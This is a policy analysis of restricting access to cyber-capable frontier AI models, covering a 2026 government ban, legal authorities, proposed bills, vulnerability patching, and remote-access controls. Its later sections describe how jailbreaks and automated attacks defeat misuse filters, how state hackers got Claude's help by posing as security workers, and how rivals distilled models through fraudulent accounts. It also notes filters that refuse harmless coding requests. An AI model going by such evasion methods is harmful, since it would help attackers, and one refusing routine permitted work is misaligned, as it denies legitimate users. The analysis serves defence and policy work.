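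The share of work under strict rules matters more than the exact slowdown. If only small groups need direct access to the weights, as Nevo argues, a company would be roughly in the top row, where it loses less than a tenth of its output even if the restricted work takes twice as long. A company that moved everybody into a SCIF would be in the bottom row. At the same slowdown, research that now takes one year would take two, and a competitor under lighter rules could overtake it.

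## What happened in 2026 when most users were shut out

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, the US government decided who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but not where they could use them. An engineer at an approved company could work from an ordinary office, and an excluded engineer could not have gained access by going to a secured building. The episode shows what can happen when most customers lose a model, but it did not test secured facilities. It also showed that the government has little legal power to confine a commercial model.

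### From voluntary testing to a ban

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on vetting advanced AI, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials were to build classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", whom they could select together with officials. The order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model. Agencies had until 1 August to set up the scheme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

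Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer's access to both models. Its older models stayed available.

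On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved customers, according to an Associated Press report carried in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI did not name them. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

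| 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Public | A small group of security partners | Not released |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers | Not released |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Over 100 US companies and agencies | About 20 customers |
| 1 to 8 July | Public | Approved US organisations | A limited group |
| From 9 July | Public | Approved organisations | Public |

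The figure of over 100 organisations comes from Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos, the more dangerous of Anthropic's two models, came back first, probably because officials could list the organisations that would use it. Fable's customers waited almost 19 days, and OpenAI's waited 13 while the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did more testing.

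The government kept a role after the public regained access. In July, CNBC reported that officials were now deciding which organisations could join the two companies' programmes for security partners (cited in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). The White House described participation as voluntary. In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that the June order had called for, but did not publish it. By October there were still no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

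### What excluded users lost

The losses were probably small, because customers had used Fable 5 for only three days and could go back to older models. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, thought the timing was lucky. He told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that suddenly losing Opus 4.8, an established Anthropic model, would have caused serious failures at companies around the world. Most companies cannot automatically switch to another provider's model, and those that can have rarely tested doing so.

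Defenders of software lost access to a better tool for a few weeks. Stamos said Fable had looked promising for automating the detection of attacks. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter he organised asking the government to lift the restrictions. The number of signatures shows how strongly the profession felt, but not how many flaws went unfixed. The directive covered only the two new models, so organisations that already had Mythos Preview may have been able to keep using it.

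*Foreign users* had the least certain access. When Mythos 5 returned, only organisations in the United States could use it at first, and at the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating to readmit its international partners. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that foreign customers might gradually move to suppliers in their own countries. Stamos cited advice from Niels Provos, a former Google security engineer, that companies should keep an open-weight model as a backup. Neither Linthicum nor Stamos gave figures for customers actually leaving.

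The effect on company revenue is equally unclear. Customers who moved from Fable to Opus were still paying Anthropic. Investors had a different worry, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and the government had shown that it could shut off the company's leading product at a few hours' notice. The forecasting company FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. That forecast concerns a delay in raising money, not lost sales.

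The ban has ended, but some honest users now get answers from a weaker model, Opus 4.8. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new misuse classifier, and the requests it flags go to that model. Anthropic admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

A longer exclusion would cost far more, and the amount depends on how much better the withdrawn model is than the next-best one. If a million engineers, whose time is worth $100 an hour, each lost ten minutes per working day, they would lose $200 million over the 12 working days of the Fable ban and about $4.2 billion over a year of 250 working days. Secured desks for a million users would cost $5 billion a year at the lowest estimate, so it would be cheaper to leave these engineers with the next-best model. If they each lost an hour a day instead, the yearly loss would be $25 billion,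 and secured desks might be worth paying for.

### The government's reasons and its critics

The government acted against Anthropic after Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, so a technique that removed all of Fable's would have given the public the abilities of Mythos. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, described the export control as a last resort. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it had refused. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that officials intervened over GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of OpenAI's safeguards.

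Stamos replied that the Amazon researchers got nothing from Fable that other public models wouldn't provide. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry believes" the action had a factual basis. Anthropic's tests support him, because every other model it tried could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but CAISI's researchers later agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

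In the government's defence, officials had little time to find out how far the technique went, and a short pause is a reasonable precaution when the worst outcome is severe. This justifies a suspension of a few days better than one of 19 days. *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026) puts part of the blame on the company, which had spent months telling people how dangerous its models were and could have agreed to re-examine the safeguards. Stamos also thought Anthropic had partly brought the trouble on itself by exaggerating Mythos's lead.

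OpenAI complied, but *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from "users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". OpenAI also called the preview the surest path to a wide release, which came within two weeks. When Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official answered that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

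The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, rejects this reply in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). It argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional when it had just watched the government disable a rival's products. The Center gives the example of an administration that secretly approves its own party's national committee for early access before an election and leaves out the other party's.

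Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got access: "No law. No process. No oversight." A ruling in August gave some support to this worry about arbitrary power, though it concerned the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, not the export directive. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights. She wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

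Most of these critics accept that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. Trahan has co-written a bill to regulate AI, and Anthropic called for a transparent process set out in law. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, proposes mandatory vetting before release, with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure getting access first. CAISI, which has $15 million a year, would need a much larger budget to do this vetting, and Sexton proposes at least $100 million.

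A facility-only rule would make it more important to select users fairly, because an excluded company would have no other lawful way to use the model. The rule would also make selection harder to check if the government kept secret both the list of users and its reasons for choosing them.

### Which laws could confine a model

A company could confine its own model without a new law by refusing to offer remote access. The government could require facility-only use in its own contracts. But the government would need legal authority to impose that rule on an unwilling developer, and the existing laws all fall short in different ways.

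*Export controls* were the basis of the June directive. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It has often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers model weights a clear fit for these laws because they are a technology that can be sent abroad. With an API, though, the weights never leave the company's servers.

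The government therefore has to argue that letting a foreigner use a model is itself an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use cloud software was not itself an export. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to extend export law to remote use, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

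The government could respond that a foreign developer might copy a model's abilities through distillation, so giving access amounts to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower argument, that a model's answer counts as controlled technology if it helps somebody build a cyberweapon. That might justify blocking such answers, but a ban on all use would also require evidence that the company's filters don't work.

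No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a US startup with employees in Canada, sued over the loss of Fable on 23 June but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Even if the government had won, it could not have used export controls to send American citizens to secured facilities, because those controls apply to foreigners. Americans lost Fable only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from everyone else. The department could perhaps license foreign nationals on condition that they used a model in a secured facility. This would at least make the rule enforceable, because staff could check each visitor's passport at the door. It would also provide the kind of physical chokepoint that the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues export controls require.

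*Atomic-energy secrecy* is stronger but narrower. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. This rule could cover a model's instructions for building a nuclear bomb, but not an exploit for a browser. Officials also can't simply classify a private company's model, because the executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls.

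The government can still impose invention secrecy orders on patent applications, as it did in the Second World War, under a 1951 law that lets inventors claim compensation. It can't use these orders against a developer that keeps its model as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent. The orders also restrict disclosure but not where people may use a machine.

The remaining option is a new law, which Mark and Scher (2025) conclude Congress would have to pass because courts now expect clear authorisation for rules of great economic importance. *Governing AI R&D*, their legal analysis, favours restricting dangerous models and treats the Atomic Energy Act as a template for such a law rather than a power the government already has over AI.

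### The First Amendment

A facility-only law would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government required him to get an arms-export licence. A federal court agreed with him that source code was a form of speech. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the extent of this protection is still uncertain.

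Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights, which are instructions for a computer, but does protect text that people use a model to write. Restricting API access could then be a *prior restraint*, where the government stops speech before it happens. Courts tolerate some licensing schemes of this kind if they have safeguards such as short deadlines and quick review by a judge. The June directive had neither, and Anthropic said the letter did not give specific details of the security concern.

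The government could defend a rule about location as regulation of a dangerous tool, since people could still say whatever they like. Output review would be much harder to defend, because an official would read what somebody had written and decide whether it could leave the building. Mark and Scher say the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety to justify a ban on publishing research.

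A government can avoid much of this difficulty by giving access only to people who agree to review. In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld such an agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it to the agency. Employees and contractors at a government facility could sign similar agreements. The case for enforcing them would be weaker if the government had first closed off every other way to use a privately owned model, because users would have little choice about signing.

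Even a lawful restraint may not last long. In 1979, a judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. About six months later, the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. A court would have the same reason to end an AI model's confinement once anyone could download an equivalent.

### Bills before Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

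| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, shows how an emergency order might work. Private auditors would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that nobody would have to decide before release whether a model was safe enough for the public.

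A regulator with the power to block a model could probably also allow its release on conditions, such as use only in secured facilities. Developers might prefer that to a complete ban. But courts would look for clear wording, so if Congress wants this option, it should write it into the law, along with rules on who may enter the facilities and how an excluded company can appeal. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, by which time developers would have replaced several generations of models.

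### How far behind the others are

Confinement protects against a model's abilities only until people can get them elsewhere. The gap between the leading models and their followers was very different from one ability to another in mid-2026:

| Ability | Leading model | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaws in Amazon's report | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model | None, in Anthropic's tests |
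| General coding | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model | A couple of percentage points on many tasks, according to Stamos |
| Writing exploits | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed American model | Less than three months, on one benchmark |
| The full abilities of Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | Future open-weight models | One to two years, by Uren's guess |

The leaders and their followers have since released newer models, so these gaps don't show the current ranking. The exploit comparison comes from OpenAI, which reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing a third as much text. However, in OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. Models may therefore catch up on a benchmark before they can do everything a skilled attacker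 wants.

Uren was thinking of models that people could run on computers at their own desks. Larger open-weight models may reach the same level sooner, because people can rent the computers to run them. GLM 5.2 is too big for ordinary home hardware, but Stamos expected many companies to run it cheaply in American data centres.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models in general ability by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old and is not specific to hacking. Together with Uren's guess, it suggests that confining a model like Mythos would delay attacks by a few months to two years. The lower end is more likely for simple attacks, and the upper end for attacks that only the best model can carry out.

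Followers may also take longer to catch up if governments punish developers for publishing dangerous weights, or if leading developers use unreleased models to speed up their own research. A ban on foreign customers could have the opposite effect by sending money and users to competitors abroad.

### What a few months are worth to defenders

A delay helps defenders if they use it to repair software before attackers have an equally capable model. They have to find each flaw, write a patch, and get people to install it. Suppose that attackers get a comparable model after *T* months, the patch takes *r* months to reach the public, and half of the remaining vulnerable machines install it every *h* months. If *T* is longer than *r*, the share of machines still exposed when the attackers catch up is:

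(½)^((*T* − *r*) ÷ *h*)

The table uses illustrative values of one month for *h* with browsers, which mostly update themselves, and six months with industrial controllers, which operators may have to shut down before updating:

| Attackers catch up after | Browser, patch ready in two weeks | Browser, patch ready in two months | Controller, patch ready in two weeks | Controller, patch ready in two months |
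|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 18% exposed | 50% exposed | 75% exposed | 89% exposed |
| 6 months | 2% | 6% | 53% | 63% |
| 12 months | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | 26% | 31% |

A three-month head start on attackers helps a great deal with browsers if the patch comes out quickly. If output review and other delays hold the patch back for two months, half of the machines are still vulnerable when the attackers catch up. For industrial controllers, three months help little either way, and faster updates would help more than stricter confinement. The US cybersecurity agency CISA pushed for faster updates on 10 June by shortening the deadlines for federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws, partly because of AI-automated attacks.

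The formula is optimistic because attackers can study a patch as soon as it comes out, without waiting for a better model. It also applies only if defenders find the flaw. A group of 20 customers can check popular programs for everyone, but will probably miss most of the specialised software in hospitals and factories. Admitting more defenders would uncover more flaws during the same delay, but would also raise the risk of leaks.

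Some security leaders doubt that the delay exists. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders must assume their adversaries already have frontier models or models almost as powerful. Stamos says the important change came in 2025, when models became better than people at finding flaws. If they are right, attackers can already find many of the same flaws with public models, and shutting defenders out only slows repairs. Confinement would still delay attacks that need the best model, such as complete exploits against well-tested software.

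Nobody knows yet whether the supply of software flaws will run out. If it does, giving defenders one good head start could leave important programs much safer for years. If each new model finds flaws that the last one missed, defenders will need a head start every time, and a government would have to keep a facility permanently and replace the model inside it every few months.

The facility and its users would have to be ready before the model was. A contractor's first top secret clearance takes about eight months, so an engineer who applied on the day a model came out would be cleared about five months after a three-month lead had ended.

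## How well controls on remote access work

By the autumn of 2026, hundreds of organisations were using restricted AI models from their own offices. The companies hosting the models relied on identity checks, filters and monitoring to prevent misuse. Tests suggest that these controls can make misuse slow and risky at a small fraction of the cost of secured rooms, but the controls have serious gaps. A private online group used Claude Mythos Preview from the day Anthropic announced it, and in November Anthropic decided its filters weren't good enough for its next models.

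### The path of a request

If the security engineer from the browser example wants to use the flaw-finding model from an ordinary office, the model's owner first checks who they are and why they need it. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, for example, requires extra identification and details of the applicant's professional work. This check keeps out people who won't give a name and makes false accounts harder to create. It does much less against someone who has stolen a customer's password, or a real engineer who plans to sell what the model finds.

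The company then gives the account a permitted-use tier, which sets what the engineer may ask for. An engineer who only repairs code might get a tier that lets the model find flaws but not write exploits. This limits the damage from one bad customer, much as a compartment does in a SCIF.

When the engineer sends a request, the model may refuse it because of its training. Misuse classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, also check both the request and the answer. Checking the answer matters because a harmless-looking question can lead the model to write something dangerous.

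The company logs the exchange and can review it later. Reviewers can catch an attack spread over many requests or accounts, which a filter that checks one exchange at a time would miss. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers, whom it later linked to the Chinese state, were using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. They had got Claude to help by claiming to do legitimate security work. Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the campaign and closed accounts as it found them, but a few of the attacks had already succeeded.

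A company can also suspend an account immediately. Toh and Jain give the example of services that let customers train a hosted model further. Researchers have used such a service to remove a model's refusals, and the developer could detect this and cut off access. But after a suspension, the engineer still has any exploit they saved and still knows where the flaw is.

These controls depend on one another. Suppose that each harmful request has a probability *q* of getting past the filters, and that each blocked request has a probability *s* of getting the account suspended. An attacker who keeps trying will get an answer before losing the account with probability:

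*q* ÷ (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *s*)

If one harmful request in a hundred gets through, the results are:

| Chance that a blocked request leads to suspension | Attacker succeeds with one account | Attacker succeeds with 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Certain, eventually | Certain, eventually |
| 10% | 9% | 85% |
| 50% | 2% | 33% |

A good filter is therefore of little use if attackers can try as often as they like, and suspensions are less effective if attackers can easily open new accounts. The formula is optimistic, because real attackers learn from each blocked request and share what works. Companies also can't simply suspend everyone whose request they block, because the filters stop many harmless requests and most of those suspended would be honest.

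### Who gets the restricted models

Anthropic began with a small group and widened it in steps:

| 2026 | Who could take part | Newest model available to them |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 50 partners that maintain critical software | Mythos Preview |
| June | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries | Mythos Preview |
| August | Companies' security teams, through a code-scanning tool | Mythos 5 |
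| October | Security professionals who qualify for one of three tiers | Mythos 5.1 |
| November | Verified US public-sector security teams, on Amazon's GovCloud | Mythos 5.2 |

The June figure comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The August release put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes, and Anthropic planned to add the model to other companies' security products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. According to Mboizi's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (2026), a person has to review the tool's results. A scanning tool may be easier to control than an open conversation with the model, because the company can decide in advance which steps the tool performs.

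In October, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security professionals less restricted versions of its other models (Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). All three new tiers include Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), so they presumably differ mainly in what the filters allow. The public versions of Anthropic's models block most cybersecurity work, so an engineer looking for browser flaws would have to join the programme or use another company's model.

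OpenAI admitted far more people early on. In April it was expanding its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. They could apply to use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model that refuses fewer legitimate security requests. Members still may not use it to steal data, create or spread malware, or test systems without permission. OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. It now calls its programme for businesses and security professionals Daybreak, and says the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

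Remote access makes large jobs practical. The consulting firm Booz Allen said that one of its analysts used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems, with code in 138 separate repositories, in 12 days. The firm estimated that the job would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. Booz Allen sells security services, so it has an interest in the comparison. Whatever the actual time saving, somebody would have had to bring all 138 repositories into a closed facility and check them before the analyst could start.

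Letting companies choose who gets access has also left out some obvious candidates. The US cybersecurity agency CISA did not have access to Mythos Preview in April (Tech Brew, *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*). In September, Anthropic reportedly left the UK AI Security Institute out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1. According to Kelly (2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*), the institute had never before missed such tests of an Anthropic model. OpenAI had given both the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to test its abilities and safeguards (OpenAI).

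### Many flaws found, few known fixes

Anthropic reported on 22 May that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software within weeks (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. By July, some of the participants had together reported at least 129,000 verified flaws, whether or not they had been fixed, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

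Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, where it could follow what happened to each flaw. The number shrank at every stage:

| Stage reached by 22 May | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Serious, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as serious | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

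Some of the 530 reports were sent unchecked because certain maintainers asked to receive the findings directly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly so they could keep up.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Many reports were still within the usual 90 days that developers get to fix a flaw before it becomes public, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work were already overloaded. By November, the 90-day limit could no longer explain much of the gap between findings and fixes. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, reported in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings and marked only 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added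 nearly 12,000 findings and just 15 fixes. VulnCheck also counted about 1,654 duplicates. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that a vast number of other programs use, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

Unannounced patches probably make the true number of fixes higher than 217, but they seem unlikely to account for most of the difference. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier found something "fishy" about the earlier figures and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's experience is evidence that it was, though the comparison is between two different versions of Firefox.

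Companies fix flaws much faster in code they own. In its first three weeks, Claude Security helped customers patch over 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. OpenAI credited its code-scanning tool, Codex Security, with contributing to more than 3,000 fixes of serious flaws by April. Wider access to a model probably means more repairs at such companies, but it may only add to the backlog of unfixed flaws at volunteer projects. Limiting the number of people who search volunteer projects' code would therefore do less harm than the number of undiscovered flaws suggests. When it expanded Glasswing in June, Anthropic said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to getting them fixed.

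### The Mythos Preview breach

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a handful of people in a private Discord group began using Mythos Preview without permission. They were still using it two weeks later, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed the breach. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had access through that job. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the effects extended beyond the contractor's systems to its own.

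The group reportedly used the model to build simple websites, not to attack anyone. This account comes from the group itself, which showed Bloomberg some documentation. One member also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models. No report suggests that the group copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. But logs help only if someone checks whether the users in them are authorized, and Anthropic, which had promised a carefully controlled release, apparently learned of the unauthorized use from a journalist.

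David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), for *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people probably had access through the roughly 40 organisations Anthropic had approved. He also inferred that China must already have gained access, since an online group had. This is possible, but there is no public evidence for it.

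The breach is a reason not to apply leak rates for government staff to a commercial programme. If 5,000 people had access to Mythos Preview, and each had a 1-in-100,000 chance of leaking in a year, the chance of any leak in the first fortnight would have been about 0.2%. One breach can't establish the true rate, but it suggests that contractors and loosely controlled accounts made the rate much higher.

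### How hard the filters are to defeat

A *jailbreak* is a technique for getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor one gets a probably harmless answer that the filters normally block. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them.

Filters can't cleanly separate attackers from defenders, because both ask a model to find flaws. Anthropic therefore sets its filters to block ambiguous requests and also a *safety margin* of requests that are probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past the filters then gets answers only to requests in that margin. The company gave Fable 5 a larger margin than any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate honest users.

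A finding by Amazon researchers prompted the government's June directive. Anthropic considers the finding a minor jailbreak and says its new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though this is weak evidence about techniques that nobody has reported yet. At the end of June, the company knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 but thought that making any model completely resistant was probably impossible. It set up a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks and began organising a team to watch for reports around the clock.

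Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. The draft criteria are how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same work. If officials had accepted such a scale before June, they might have had less reason to shut off the whole model.

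The most detailed public test results concern an Anthropic system called Constitutional Classifiers, which mainly blocks help with chemical and biological weapons:

| | First version, early 2025 | Improved version, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | About 3,700 hours, in a public contest | About 1,700 hours |
| What testers found | Four people passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak | One serious weakness, no universal jailbreak |
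| Harmless requests refused | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filters | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | 24% | About 1% |

Anthropic ran or paid for these tests. The independent UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that finding them was getting harder. For biological misuse, its experts needed about ten minutes to jailbreak one model and over seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later.

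In February 2026, researchers at the institute described an automated attack that defeated filters from Anthropic and OpenAI. The filters blocked a great many of its requests before it succeeded, and the researchers concluded that companies need to look for patterns across requests as well as judge each one. This matches the formula above, in which a filter that attackers can test without limit eventually fails.

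Filters for hacking are likely to refuse more honest requests than filters for biological weapons. Few customers need to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but programmers look for flaws in code every day. Fable 5 originally sent questions to a weaker model in up to 5% of sessions, a hundred times the 0.05% in the table. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's filters covered several subjects. They still suggest that wrongful refusals are a bigger burden on honest users than the extra computing.

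The computing needed for filters is cheap. An engineer who runs AI agents all day might use about $15,400 of computing capacity a year, at the price of Amazon's planned government data centres. If the filters add 1%, they cost about $150 a year, compared with up to $56,000 for a secured desk. The $150 excludes the salaries of staff who design the filters, review logs and vet applicants, but a company can spread those over millions of customers.

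### Distillation through false accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said the accounts had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 per account, which a busy customer could reach in a few weeks. A limit on each account would have done little to stop this, so the company had to look for signs that accounts were coordinated, such as shared payment details and similar questions.

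Anthropic said it had detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Closing the accounts stopped the companies from collecting more answers but didn't remove the ones they already had.

Anthropic competes with these companies and has lobbied for tighter export controls on China, so it has reasons to stress the threat. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much the answers improved their models, since all three also do substantial research of their own. The case is still good evidence that identity checks on an ordinary public service won't keep out a well-funded rival. A trusted-access programme with a few hundred known organisations should be much harder to exploit this way, because 24,000 new accounts would stand out.

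### The pause on new releases

Anthropic's judgement of its own safeguards changed twice in 2026. In May it wrote that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards to release a model like Mythos Preview to the public. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5. It had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch. Johnson reported that by the end of November Anthropic had paused general releases because it thought its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models.

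A filter that is good enough for one model may not be for the next. If a new model's most dangerous answers could do ten times as much harm, the filter would have to let through a tenth as many to keep expected damage the same. Developers therefore have to improve their filters about as fast as their models become more dangerous, and the pause suggests that Anthropic had fallen behind.

The pause applied to new models for the general public. On the day Amodei announced it, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards than the public version, to verified security teams in the US public sector. The company evidently trusted its ability to choose users more than its ability to filter strangers' requests. That is reasonable, although in the April breach it was the control over who used the model that failed, rather than the filters.

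Outsiders have had few opportunities to judge whether the filters are ready. According to Johnson, Anthropic has started to address this by giving staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access to its models similar to its own employees'. When the pause ends, these staff could tell the public whether the classifiers have improved, if the company lets them publish their findings.

### Which failures a guarded room would have prevented

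Facility-only use would have prevented some of these failures completely and made no difference to others:

| Failure | Would a guarded room have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Strangers using Mythos Preview | Yes, unless an insider brought them into the building |
| State hackers using Claude in 2025 | Yes, unless one of them passed the vetting |
| Distillation through false accounts | Almost entirely |
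| Jailbreaks of a public model | Only by removing the public model |
| A vetted user selling an exploit | No |
| Slow patching | No, and output review could make it slower |

The difference is greatest for distillation. If each of the 16 million answers had 500 words, a spy copying them by hand at 40 words a minute would need about 1,700 years of full-time work. The spy could copy only the most useful answers, but distillation usually takes far more text than anyone could carry out on paper or in memory.

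If a model ran without its safeguards inside a secured facility, jailbreaks would matter less, and the facility would depend instead on vetting and on the guards and reviewers at the door. An operator might therefore want to keep the filters and logs running inside too, and relax them only for each user's project.

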